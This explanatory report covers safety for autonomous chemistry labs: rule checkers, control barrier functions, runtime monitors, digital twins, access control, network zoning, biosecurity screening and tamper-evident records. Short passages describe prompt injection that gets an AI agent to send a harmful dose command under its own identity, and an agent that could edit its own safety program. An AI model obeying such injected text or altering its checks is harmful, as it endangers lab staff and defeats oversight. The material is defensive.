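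RABIT detected one error only when the simulator was running. When a programmer told one of the arms to move to an impossible position, the arm ignored the command without reporting an error. If that position was meant to take the arm around an obstacle, the next command would send it straight into the obstacle.

RABIT raised no false alarms during the tests, which matters because people stop using checks that interrupt them unnecessarily. Staff at a second laboratory the team visited had stopped using their safety sensors because of frequent false alarms and malfunctions.

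The checks added about 0.03 seconds to each command, or about 2 seconds with the simulator, mostly because the simulator opened a graphical display each time. On a run as long as AutoDNA's, with 11,382 operations, they would add about six minutes without the simulator and over six hours with it. Six hours is only about 3% of that run's length, so many laboratories could accept the delay. A stop command should skip the queue in either case.

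Setting up the tool took more effort. After half an hour of training, one Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment, and the team then spent about four hours correcting the entries. One location had a minus sign instead of a plus sign, an error that would make the software apply a correct rule to the wrong place. The researcher could not have managed the set-up alone, and recommended the tool in its current state mainly for training new graduate students.

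RABIT represents every device as a box, does not detect people, and has no rule about reaction heat. The published version would therefore allow the four-minute dose.

### Later rule checkers

Other groups have since tried to reduce the work of writing rules. Yang, Ji and colleagues (*LabGuard*, 2026) trained a language model to turn written laboratory rules into checks that software can run. If a rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, for example, the model has to extract the two substances, the relevant actions (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to test, and the response (blocking the action).

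The researchers tested the checks on 100 simulated scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. Checks compiled from the model's translations caught 41 of the 70, with seven false alarms. Checks compiled from people's own annotations of the rules caught 54, with four false alarms. The remaining 16 unsafe scenarios needed types of check that the software did not have, such as tracking the heat of a reaction. Better translation would help, but it would not cover the reactor cell's main hazard. Yang and colleagues say that their results, which all come from simulation, do not establish safety in a real laboratory.

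In *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a real robot arm poured and mixed solutions until they reached a target acidity. Software checked whether each command was well formed, fitted the progress of the experiment, and was physically possible. For example, it would not let the arm pick up the acidity meter while it was still holding a test tube. Across three AI models, the software blocked an average of six actions per run, which fell to 0.67 once the models could consult records of earlier runs. This drop suggests that the models' proposals improved. But the figures count only blocked actions, so we can't tell from them how many harmful actions got through or how many of the blocked ones were harmless.

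The rules can also fail when the information they use is wrong. In *LabApprentice* (2026), an AI agent controls a laboratory robot arm through a program with fixed limits. The program refuses any movement that is faster than 30 degrees a second or whose planned starting position differs from the arm's actual joint position by more than 2 degrees. The second check catches an agent working from outdated information about the arm's position. The program also keeps the tool out of boxes drawn around the equipment, but the agent supplies those boxes. If the agent is mistaken about where the centrifuge stands, the box will be in the wrong place and the program may approve a movement that causes a collision. The researchers told the agent not to edit the program, but making editing impossible would give stronger protection.

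### Correcting a command instead of refusing it

Some commands need only a small adjustment to be safe, and refusing them would waste an experiment. Control barrier functions are one way to calculate the adjustment. The method starts with a function h(x) that measures the safety margin in state x. The safe set contains every state where h(x) ≥ 0.

Take a recipe whose vessel must not exceed 80 °C. If T is the temperature, the margin is h = 80 − T. The method limits how fast the margin may shrink:

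dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ sets how quickly the system may approach the limit. With γ = 0.1 per minute and a limit of 80 °C, a vessel at 70 °C has a margin of 10 degrees and may warm by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1 °C a minute. At 78 °C it may warm by at most 0.2 °C a minute, and at 80 °C it may not warm at all. Even if the vessel always warms as fast as the rule allows, the margin halves about every seven minutes and never reaches zero. A larger γ would let the vessel warm faster at first but could require a sharper correction near the limit.

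To apply the rule, the software needs a model of how a command changes the state. *Safe-SDL* uses the general form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f(x) is what the system does by itself, u is the command, and g(x) is the effect of the command. The software then picks the u that is closest to the planner's request (it minimises the squared difference) among those that satisfy the rule.

Suppose the vessel is at 78 °C, the reaction is releasing 12 watts, and the planner requests 10 watts of cooling. The contents take 162 joules to warm by one degree, so the 2 watts left over would heat them by about 0.74 °C a minute. The rule allows 0.2 °C a minute, which corresponds to 0.54 watts of net heating. The software therefore raises the cooling to 11.46 watts. If the planner had requested 15 watts, the software would not have changed the command.

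A system that starts in the safe set is mathematically guaranteed to stay there only under certain conditions, one of which is that the equipment is strong enough. If the reaction releases 25 watts and the circuit can remove only 20, no available command satisfies the rule, and the vessel warms from 78 to 80 °C in about 65 seconds. For such a reaction, 80 − T isn't a valid control barrier function, because the definition requires that a command satisfying the rule exist in every safe state.

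The team can solve this by choosing a better margin. For the reactor cell's usual recipe, it can use the peak temperature that would follow a cooling failure, which must stay below 77 °C:

h = 77 − (T + 56u_r)

u_r is the unreacted fraction of the dose. If this margin gets small, the software can stop the pump. With the pump and heater off, the predicted peak can't rise even if the cooling fails, because the liquid warms only as the reagent is used up. A safe command is therefore always available. Dupasquier and colleagues' feed controller enforced a similar limit in a real vessel, though with simulated reaction heat.

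The model must also be accurate. In the recipe with the 80 °C limit, if the reaction releases 15 watts but the model assumes 12, the software orders too little cooling and the vessel passes 80 °C in under two minutes. Yu explains in *Safety-Critical Control for Robots*, a textbook chapter, that the method should drive a system back to the safe set after noise pushes it out. A lasting error in the model may prevent this. Above 80 °C, the software adds only 0.27 watts of cooling for each degree of excess, so if the reaction kept releasing 15 watts, the vessel would settle at about 91 °C, where the added cooling would make up the missing 3 watts.

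A sensor error has a simpler effect. If the probe reads 3 °C low, the software will hold the vessel at 83 °C while recording 80 °C. Lowering the limit to 77 °C would allow for an error of that size, but not for a probe that has come out of the liquid.

Limits can also conflict. Extra cooling keeps the temperature down but lets reagent accumulate, so the software has to satisfy both limits at once and needs a fallback for when it can't.

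*Safe-SDL* recommends running these calculations on dedicated hardware, separate from the planning software. Its main chemical example, in which software rejects the sudden addition of a catalyst, includes a timeline of the decisions but no reactor measurements. The paper otherwise relies largely on the designs of existing systems to support its proposal, and leaves deployment results to later versions.

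### Rules that stay active during a wait

A check that runs only when a command arrives cannot detect a fault between commands. After the dose, the reactor cell may wait an hour for its next command, during which the coolant could fail or the stirrer could stop. Zhang, Wu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Safe-SDL*, therefore combine checks before each command with timed rules that remain active throughout the reaction.

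They write these rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements over time. Their main example is

□[0,τ] (T ≤ T_crit and F ≤ F_max and d ≥ d_safe)

The square means "at every moment", here from the start until time τ. Throughout that period, the temperature T and the robot's contact force F must stay at or below their limits, and the robot must stay at least d_safe from protected glassware.

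The software also calculates how close the system is to breaking the rule. It divides each margin by a fixed scale so that degrees, newtons and centimetres become comparable, and takes the smallest result as the overall margin. Suppose the vessel is 5 °C below its limit on a scale of 5 °C, the force is 2 newtons below its limit on a scale of 10, and the arm has 4 centimetres to spare on a scale of 10. The scaled margins are 1, 0.2 and 0.4, so the overall margin is 0.2. If the force rises by 1.5 newtons, the overall margin falls to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the software would then block further commands and start the safe response.

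Missing or outdated data have the same effect as a small margin. During a wait, a frozen sensor that keeps repeating 60 °C looks like a stable reaction unless the software checks when each reading was taken. The software also does not count predictions as proof. If a rule covers the next hour and only 20 minutes have passed, the software treats the result as undecided, even if a simulation predicts no trouble.

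Other timed rules for the reactor cell could require the pump to stop within two seconds of a loss of coolant flow, or limit how long a reactive mixture may stay hot. Engineers can sometimes prove that the control software obeys short rules like these. *Safe-SDL* describes a robot system called Safe-ROS in which a program checks every possible sequence of inputs to a model of the controller. However, the proof applies only to that model, and the sensor drivers and network software around the controller usually receive only ordinary testing.

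Zhang, Wu and colleagues have built the basic control software, with device connections and an event log. The timed safety monitor is still a proposal, and they have yet to run safety tests on hardware. They plan to introduce faults and measure how often the system breaks a rule, how many hazardous actions it intercepts, how many normal actions it blocks by mistake, and how long it takes to reach a safe state. They rightly add that a record without accidents means little unless the tests were demanding. Their rule also doesn't cover chemical, pressure or biological hazards unless someone has written them into it. Any hazards left out would need separate controls and human approval.

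### What digital twins miss

A digital twin can find problems that a list of rules does not cover, but only those that follow from what it models. The three twins in the table model quite different things.

| Digital twin | What it models | Examples of what it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RABIT's simulator | The path of one arm past box-shaped equipment | A second moving arm, or a vial in the gripper | Tests with seeded errors |
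| VERID | Volumes, containers, pipette tips and positions | Liquid clinging to tips, layers in a well | Dye and water on a real liquid-handling robot |
| *Safe-SDL*'s proposed twin | Motion, heat and reactions | Reactions that its model lacks | No measurements |

Delley and colleagues used a system called VERID to stop an AI agent from lowering eight pipette tips into a trough that was too short. Before each block of commands, VERID copies the current state of the laboratory and simulates the block on the copy, fast-forwarding through any waiting time. It can reject a block that would draw liquid from an empty well, overfill a container, run out of tips or pipette into a plate with its lid on. It repeats the check just before the robot starts, in case something has changed since.

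The record also helps after a fault. During one run, communication failed while the robot was diluting the fourth of four dyes. VERID had kept the state of the first three, so the agent continued from that point.

The same experiment exposed an error that the simulation had missed. One of the eight pipette channels appeared to deliver 28 to 47% too little dye. The agent ran a new test in which a different channel stayed out of the mixing step, and the apparent fault moved to that channel. The original channel had delivered the correct amount, while the other seven had delivered too much. Their tips had mixed concentrated dye beforehand, and a film of it stuck to the inner walls and later washed into the wells. The film added 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre transfer, or about 41%. VERID tracks volumes, but its model did not include the film.

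An extra 41% of dye caused a wrong measurement, but the same excess of a reactive chemical could be dangerous. Delley and colleagues also describe rules against hazardous combinations of chemicals, but their experiments used food colouring and water, so they could not test those rules.

The most important number in the reactor cell's twin is the speed of the reaction. Set to the usual 10% a minute, the twin predicts a safe peak of 76 °C if cooling fails after a 33-minute dose. If an impurity halves the true speed, the twin still approves the dose, but 49% of the reagent remains unreacted and the peak is 87 °C, above the boiling point.

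*Safe-SDL* suggests simulating a range of possible values instead of a single one. If the team knows only that the speed is between 5 and 10% a minute, the software should approve a dose only if it is safe at 5%, which means taking about 64 minutes. The extra half hour is needed because the team hasn't measured the speed more precisely. *Safe-SDL* also recommends quick, simple models for routine operations and slower, detailed ones for new materials or extreme conditions. But detailed models still need measured data, which may not exist for a compound that nobody has made before.

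## Access, cybersecurity and screening of requests

A perfect digital twin could show that a dose keeps the vessel below 77 °C, but not whether the person who ordered it was allowed to or what they want the product for. Suppose someone logs in at midnight with the password of a chemist who has left the company, and orders 12 vessels of a toxic compound. The starting materials are all on the cell's list, and the recipe uses 40-minute doses at 60 °C. The pump, stirrer and safeguards all work correctly, and the cell completes the order by morning.

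An identity check could have stopped that order. It would not stop a real employee from running the reactor without training, so the company also needs rules about who may operate which equipment. A qualified chemist who wants to make a poison would meet both requirements, so someone also has to examine the work itself.

### Who is asking

Anyone who learns a password can use it to log in. A hardware security key is harder to misuse. At login, the website sends the key a random number, and the key signs it with a secret that never leaves the device. The signature is valid for only one web address, so a fake login page can't collect one that works on the real site. The company running the lab or factory must also close the accounts of people who leave, so that nobody can use those accounts to place orders.

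Programs need identities too. The planner can sign each command, and the device controller can refuse any command whose signature is missing or wrong. The signature should also cover the command's identifying key, so that an intruder can't record a genuine dose command and send it again. Many older industrial devices cannot check signatures. Modbus, a common protocol from 1979, originally had no way to verify a sender, so any computer with network access to a pump that uses the original version can run it. Engineers can put a small gateway in front of the pump to check signatures.

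Identity checks offer little protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that an AI agent will read. The agent then sends the harmful command under its own valid identity, so checking the signature confirms that the agent sent the command but not that a chemist wanted it.

### What each account may do

Least privilege means that each person and program has only the permissions their work requires. In the reactor cell, the accounts might look like this.

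| Account | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Propose recipes inside the operating domain | Change the domain or approve new chemicals |
| Chemist | Approve a night's work | Edit the safety controller's program |
| Technician | Run the pump with water for tests | Start a reaction |
| Outside maintenance firm | Read the fault log during a booked visit | Send commands |

Anyone may stop the cell.

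AI agents often have more access than they need, because broad access is easier to set up. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warn about this and about agents acting faster than people can review their actions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also recommends giving each agent its own identity and matching the controls to its autonomy, according to Darktrace's *AI agents securing the path from intent to action*.

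A less obvious problem arises when one agent works for several people. Suppose the planner may run the reactor at up to 65 °C, but a student may order runs only up to 60 °C. If the software checks only the planner's permissions, the student can get 65 °C by asking the planner. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. The solution is to require that both of them have permission:

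permitted actions = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the actions that appear in both sets. The student's requests then stop at 60 °C, however the student words them.

Permission to work within a limit should also be separate from permission to change it. The two were not separate for the injection limit in the Toronto test. Permissions should expire, too. If the planner's key works for only one night, someone who steals it can't use it the following week.

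### Approval by two people

Some actions, such as widening the operating domain, overriding an interlock or making an unfamiliar reactive compound, are serious enough to need approval from two people. Each person approves from their own account, and the software ties the approval to the exact version they saw. If somebody later changes a temperature setting from 60 °C to 65 °C, both approvals lapse.

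Suppose each reviewer approves 1 in 20 bad requests. Two independent reviewers would both approve only 1 in 400. But if the second reviewer copies the first one's decision half the time, both would approve about 1 in 38. Two safety channels that share a sensor have a similar problem. The second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the first one's answer. Two AI agents should not count as two people, particularly if they run on the same model, because a hidden instruction that fools one will probably fool the other.

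The main drawback is delay. If the planner requests a wider limit at two in the morning, the request has to wait. Tightening a limit usually makes the cell safer, so one person should be able to do it alone.

### Separating the networks

IEC 62443 is the main series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Engineers who follow it group equipment with similar security needs into zones and restrict the connections between zones, which the standards call conduits. A reactor cell, for example, could have four zones.

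| Zone | Contents | What may enter over the network |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Email and web browsers | Ordinary internet traffic |
| Planning | AI planner and recipe database | Requests from logged-in users |
| Control | Device controllers, pump and robot arm | Commands that have passed the checks |
| Safety | Coolant cut-off and door interlock | Nothing |

If the network is divided into zones, an infected office laptop has no direct route to the pump. An intruder would have to take over the planner and find a harmful command that still passes the checks. Zones can't stop such a command, because it arrives over a permitted connection.

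The team also sets a target security level for each zone. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks by simple means. Level 3 protects against skilled attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources. These levels are easily confused with safety integrity levels (SILs), which are based on failure rates and don't measure protection against intruders. A cut-off valve that qualifies for SIL 3 may still be easy to tamper with.

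Safety controllers need the strictest separation from other systems, because anyone who controls both a process and its safety system can cause an accident and disable the protection against it. In 2017, intruders used malware called Triton to get into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down without a disaster.

The reactor cell's safety controller can report its readings through a link that physically carries data in only one direction. To change the controller's program, a technician has to open a locked cabinet and turn a key. This protects the program well unless someone leaves the key in place. A network intruder cannot alter the second channel's mechanical thermostat. However, engineers cannot repair the safety controller remotely and have to install every security update by hand.

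### Official advice on AI in industrial control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out advice from nine government agencies in seven countries. It covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment.

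The agencies distinguish between predictive models and language models. Predictive models typically work close to the machines, for example to detect a motor that is starting to fail, while language models typically work in business systems, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false information.

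The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. A person can't approve every operation in a run as long as AutoDNA's, but for AI that updates control logic, they suggest safety thresholds or changes of state at which a human steps in. In the reactor cell, a chemist could approve the night's limits and then review the planner's proposals only if they exceed those limits.

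The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI standing access to that network. This works for software that predicts breakdowns, which only needs to read data, but it can't fully work for a self-driving laboratory, because the planner also has to send recipes in. As a compromise, the reactor cell's planner could leave each recipe in a holding area outside the control zone without ever opening a connection to the pump. A small program inside the zone would then collect and check the recipe.

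CISA and its partners also want operators to be able to switch off AI features and return to conventional automation or manual control. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand. The reactor cell's night runs need an automatic fallback in any case.

The guidance is voluntary, and the nine agencies wrote it for critical infrastructure such as power and water. It sets out what they consider prudent for industrial equipment, but it contains no accident figures or test results to show how much each measure reduces the risk.

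### The warnings of late 2026

A year later, the same agencies warned about attackers using AI. Their main concern was "agentic offensive frameworks", attack software in which a language model divides a goal into steps, runs hacking tools, reads the results and chooses the next step. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) notes that in the campaigns documented so far, humans still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks.

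The NCSC reported on 24 November that AI-driven attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its finding that none of the weaknesses exploited were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But an attacker may now take minutes to find a forgotten key or unprotected interface that might previously have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks are noisy, so for now they are easy to detect. The warning covers organisations in several sectors and does not single out industrial equipment.

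CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reports that the agency has responded to numerous incidents involving these tools, including some at critical infrastructure organisations. Operators of industrial equipment are therefore among the targets, but the attackers may not have reached the equipment itself, since an attack on a water company, for example, may involve only its billing computers. The Hacker News notes that CISA gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

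The FBI followed with a warning on 5 December that campaigns since at least October had targeted "multiple critical infrastructure sectors" (quoted in Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It named no victims, and neither the FBI nor the other agencies described an attacker moving a machine or altering a safety controller.

The NCSC also considers it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware by 2028, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Ransomware locks computers until the owner pays. It can stop production without infecting a controller, because a factory that loses its recipes and schedules may have to shut down.

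These warnings are good evidence that companies that run industrial equipment face faster and more frequent attacks, but they provide little evidence of how often an attack causes physical harm.

A fast attack is especially dangerous when nobody is in the building. Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state, using a tool called ARTEX, in several cases went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. If a similar attack on the reactor cell's owner began at seven in the evening, the attackers could have that access by ten, nine hours before the first chemist arrived. Cloud access would not give them control of the pump, but it could give them control of the planner if the planner runs there.

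CISA recommends phishing-resistant logins, least-privilege access and separate network zones. It also recommends naming people who are authorised to contain an attack using steps they have already tested. Containment needs extra care where machines are involved, because disconnecting the planner in the middle of a dose is safe only if the controller then brings the reactor to its safe state. The team should include this disconnection in its tests with water.

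### Operational safety and biosecurity

Even if nobody breaks in, an authorised user can ask for something harmful. James Zou made this point in the commentary accompanying the AutoDNA paper, writing that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity," as Turner reports. Biosecurity here means preventing people from deliberately misusing biology to cause harm.

AutoDNA simulates its control code before running it. Turner says this might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. But a machine can use much the same pipetting and heating steps to build a harmless piece of DNA and a dangerous one, so both would pass the simulation. Zou proposes screening experiments before a laboratory carries them out.

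The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks doubts that AutoDNA has enough human oversight, because users are no longer involved in an operation once they have set it up and can't keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan that requires human authorisation at certain steps and provides a way to monitor and pause experiments. Authorisation would let someone judge the purpose of the work, while monitoring and pausing would address Lucks's concern about losing track of it.

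AutoDNA's demonstrations involved no cells or animals. Turner notes that the paper neither shows that novices could do dangerous work with AutoDNA nor measures how much it would help them.

### Screening at remotely operated laboratories

A laboratory that works for remote customers may never meet them, so it has to check who they are. It can confirm that a customer's organisation exists, that the person works there and that the request fits what the organisation does. It can also check the customer's name against official sanctions lists. A university chemistry group's order for a new dye would raise little concern, but the laboratory should phone an unknown company with no address that asks for a toxic compound.

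Materials screening covers both inputs and products. For DNA, software compares the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. For chemicals, it compares the starting materials, the intermediates and the product with lists of controlled substances. Lists work best for known hazards, and a newly designed molecule may not be on any of them.

Reviewing the whole plan can reveal concerns that no single item would. A reagent may be harmless in a milligram test but worrying in a kilogram order, and a product's destination can matter as much as its chemistry. The reviewer therefore needs to see the steps, quantities, intended product and recipient. If an AI agent later makes a change that affects a material, a quantity or the product, the laboratory should screen the plan again. A change of equipment alone, such as AutoDNA's switch to a thermal cycler, needs a safety check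 but no new screening.

Many legal duties fall on whoever physically holds or makes a dangerous material, including a remotely operated laboratory. In the United States, for example, an organisation must register with the government before possessing certain pathogens and toxins. Countries that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention must prohibit anyone on their territory from making chemical weapons, including on a customer's behalf.

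Screening rules have focused on synthetic DNA and RNA. A US framework published in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, but in May 2025 a presidential order directed officials to revise or replace it. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. These measures deal mainly with the supply of genetic material and do not call for a remotely operated laboratory to review the rest of a customer's experiment. Review of the whole plan therefore depends largely on the laboratory's own policy and any conditions set by the customer's funder or institution. The laboratory is better placed to do this review than a DNA supplier, which may see only a sequence.

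### False refusals, confidentiality and divided work

Harmful requests are probably rare, so even an accurate screen will mostly flag legitimate ones. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 requests a year, two of them harmful, and its software flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of legitimate ones. On average, it will flag about 100 legitimate requests and 1.8 harmful ones. If the laboratory refused every flagged request, about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. Many would affect researchers who study dangerous organisms to make vaccines or tests, because their requests look most like harmful ones.

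It makes more sense for the software to pass flagged requests to a person. Reviewing about 102 requests a year at half an hour each would take 51 hours, which most laboratories could spare. Reviewers could also approve a project once and let its routine repeat requests through, provided the materials and quantities stay the same.

Confidentiality makes screening harder. A drug company may not want an outside laboratory to know why it is making a compound, and a database of customers' plans could attract thieves. Cryptographic methods can be used to compare a DNA order with a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the order to the organisation running the check. This comparison cannot establish the purpose of a whole experiment, so somebody has to read the plan. The laboratory can limit access to a few reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements and delete details it no longer needs.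 A customer who still will not explain a hazardous request should not expect the laboratory to carry it out.

Researchers often divide work between several providers for ordinary reasons such as price and equipment, and then no provider sees the whole project. Screening at one laboratory therefore can't rule out misuse. Providers could share information about requests they have refused, but this would put more confidential research at risk, and one provider's mistake could lead others to turn away an innocent customer. Under a narrower arrangement, providers would share only serious cases that a human reviewer has confirmed, and the customer could appeal.

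These limits are reasons to keep the other safeguards, but screening is still useful. It is one of the few measures in the reactor cell that check an experiment's purpose, and it can stop a harmful experiment before any work begins.

Turner argues that evaluators should test what users can do with the complete system, including whether screening catches prohibited experiments before they run, and that such tests must let AI agents take actions as well as write text. A laboratory could test its screening safely by temporarily adding harmless compounds to its prohibited list and submitting disguised requests for them along with ordinary work. It would then count the prohibited requests that the screening missed and the ordinary ones it refused. If the screening caught all of 60 prohibited requests, the true miss rate for requests of that kind could still be as high as about 5% (at the 95% confidence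 level).

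## Traceable records

When a batch is found to be contaminated or a vessel overheats, someone has to work out what happened, sometimes weeks later. If the reactor cell was running unattended at night, the investigator depends on the cell's records.

Suppose vessel 7 overheated at midnight. The investigator needs to know who requested the work, what they asked for, and which versions of the planning software and its AI model turned the request into a dose. The investigator also needs to know which checks the dose passed, what the pump did and what the sensors measured. If any of this information is missing, several explanations remain possible. Without the model's version number, for example, the team can't tell whether last week's update caused the overheating and may have to stop every cell that uses the same planner.

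Zhang, Wu and colleagues propose labelling each failed run by the first event that kept it from finishing normally. The labels distinguish a bad proposal by the AI model, a badly formed command, an unavailable device, a hardware fault and a stop by the safety software. If a pump jams and the safety software then halts the run, the hardware fault is the main label and the safety stop is a secondary one. Otherwise, a safety check that worked might look like the cause of the failure.

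### One dose, from proposal to measurement

In the same proposal, every event has its own identifier and a link to the events that caused it. A record of one dose in the reactor cell could look like this.

| No. | Event | Caused by | Cell's clock | Pump's clock | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 701 | Proposal | 688 | 23:10:04.2 | | Planner, version 3.1, proposes 20 ml over 40 minutes for vessel 7 |
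| 702 | Approval | 701, 655 | 23:10:05.0 | | All checks passed, with the stirrer at 240 revolutions a minute and the liquid at 60.1 °C |
| 703 | Command | 702 | 23:10:05.2 | | Software sends the dose to the pump |
| 704 | Device reply | 703 | 23:10:05.5 | 23:08:35.4 | Pump accepts the command |
| 705 | Completion | 704 | 23:50:05.9 | 23:48:35.8 | Pump reports 20.0 ml delivered |
| 706 | Measurement | 705 | 23:50:08.0 | | Reagent bottle is 18.0 g lighter |

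Event 688 is the analysis of vessel 6, which led the planner to choose this dose. Event 655 is the chemist's approval of the night's work. An investigator can follow the links from the measurement back to the chemist.

The last two rows measure the same dose with different instruments. The pump counts its turns, and the balance weighs the bottle. A millilitre of this reagent weighs 0.9 grams, so 18.0 grams is 20 millilitres, which matches the pump's figure. If a technician had fitted tubing 25% wider, the pump would still report 20.0 millilitres, but the bottle would be about 28 grams lighter. The mismatch would be in the record from the first dose, even if nobody had written down the change of tubing.

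The record also needs the circumstances of the run, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues list as the software version, the configuration, the calibration files, the AI model's random seed and any operator override. They would keep the exact bytes that the software and the device exchanged, because a summary may hide the fault. Their software must save the proposal and the check results before it sends a new command. A full disk would then stop the dose from starting, which is safer than running it unrecorded.

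With such a record, a team can replay a run by repeating only the checks, sending the commands to a digital twin, or repeating approved steps on the real equipment. A replay on the twin might show whether the new version of the planner would have proposed the same dose, but it will repeat any mistake in how the twin models the chemistry.

Much of this has been designed but not yet built. The existing event log records the time each entry arrived but does not yet link causes to effects.

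Delley and colleagues have tested record-keeping on real laboratory equipment with their digital twin, VERID. It saves the modelled state of the laboratory before, during and after each block of commands, films the work from above and from the side, and links each line of code to its hardware commands and video frames. When a series of dye dilutions went wrong, the AI agent had only the measurements and suggested poor mixing as the cause. The command log alone would have shown only that the robot had carried out its instructions. By comparing the log with the side-view video, the operator found dense dye at the bottom of the wells and a second fault. Some pipette tips were pressing flat against the floor of the wells, which partly blocked them. After the fix, each step diluted the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99, close to the intended 2.

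### Clocks that disagree

In the table, the pump's clock runs 90 seconds slow, which could mislead an investigator. Suppose the coolant fails at 23:30:00 by the cell's clock, and the pump logs that it stopped at 23:28:32. The pump would appear to have stopped about a minute and a half before the coolant failed. Adding the missing 90 seconds shows that it stopped at 23:30:02, two seconds after the failure, as it should have.

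The cell can measure the difference by requesting the time from the pump. If it sends the request at 12:00:00.0 and receives the reply "11:58:30.1" at 12:00:00.2, the pump probably read its clock about halfway between, at 12:00:00.1. The offset is then 90 seconds, with an error of at most a tenth of a second. The cell has to repeat the measurement, because a clock that loses two seconds a day is off by a minute after a month.

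Ordinary clocks can also jump. When summer time ends, an hour of the night occurs twice, so two doses an hour apart can carry the same time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore record the device's own time, the time on a clock that only runs forwards, and the measured offset. They also warn that the order in which messages arrive doesn't prove which event caused which, because one message may have travelled more slowly. The corrected clocks can't put two events a twentieth of a second apart in order, but the link from a reply to its command still shows which came first.

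### Following a bad bottle

Links between records are most useful when every system describes them in the same way. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a common way to describe them, called PROV, in 2013. It has three basic categories. Entities are things, such as a bottle, a recipe or a data file. Activities, such as dosing, are events that use or produce entities. Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible.

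In PROV, the dose is an activity that used bottle 41 and the contents of vessel 7, and generated a new mixture. The planner was associated with the dose and acted on behalf of the chemist. If a supplier announces a month later that bottle 41 was mislabeled, software can follow these links forward from the bottle to every mixture that contains its reagent, then to every product made from those mixtures. Without the links, the company might have to discard everything it made that month.

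PROV also includes consistency rules. For example, nothing can use an entity before it exists, so software can reject a record in which the analysis of a mixture precedes the dose that produced it. These rules catch contradictions, but they can't detect a false record that is consistent.

### Revealing later changes

Someone who caused an accident may be tempted to edit the record afterwards. A hash makes this harder. It is a short code that a program calculates from some data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. In a hash chain, each code also depends on the one before it:

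hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function, and hₙ is the code for entry n. A toy version starts from zero and, for each dose, multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the dose in millilitres and keeps the last three digits. Three doses of 20 millilitres give the codes 20, 640 and 860. If somebody later changes the first dose to 30, the codes become 30, 950 and 470, so changing the first entry also changes the last code. With only a thousand possible codes, a forger could easily find a false entry that gives the correct code. SHA-256, a common hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, too many for such a search to be feasible.

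An administrator could still change an entry and recalculate every code after it. To prevent this, the cell can send its latest code every hour to another organisation, which keeps a copy. A forger then has at most an hour to change an entry unnoticed. Zhang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their log lacks such protection against someone with privileged access.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the cell made it. If a loose temperature probe reads too low, the chain will preserve the wrong number. It also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

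### Rules from drug manufacturing

Nobody can tell by looking at a tablet whether its maker tested it properly, so drug manufacturers work under detailed rules for electronic records. The US rules, 21 CFR Part 11, date from March 1997 (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997). The controls they list include testing systems for accuracy, limiting access, keeping records retrievable and giving inspectors complete copies. Companies must also keep computer-generated audit trails with the date and time of each operator's entries and actions. A correction must not hide the earlier entry (Code of Federal Regulations, 2003), so if a technician corrects 30 millilitres to 20, both numbers must stay visible.

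The European Union's counterpart is Annex 11 of its guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The current version took effect in 2011, according to Clinical Pathways' *EU Commission Releases Draft Annex 11* (2025). In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, published a much longer draft replacement, *Annex 11*.

Under the draft, an audit trail shows who made a change, what the old and new values were, when it happened and why. No user should be able to edit it. Only an administrator with no part in production may switch it off, and doing so must create an entry. People may not share accounts that can change data. The system must also log every alarm and who acknowledged it. In the earlier example of a warning email to six people, such a log would at least have shown that nobody had responded.

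The draft also defines ALCOA, an acronym for five qualities that regulators expect of data. The reactor cell's data could fall short on each of them.

| Quality | A breach in the reactor cell |
|---|---|
| Attributable | Three technicians share a login, so nobody can tell which of them raised a limit |
| Legible | The log contains fault codes that only a former employee understood |
| Contemporaneous | The software writes up the whole night's doses at seven in the morning |
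| Original | The company keeps a printed graph and deletes the readings behind it |
| Accurate | A loose probe records 45 °C when the liquid is at 60 °C |

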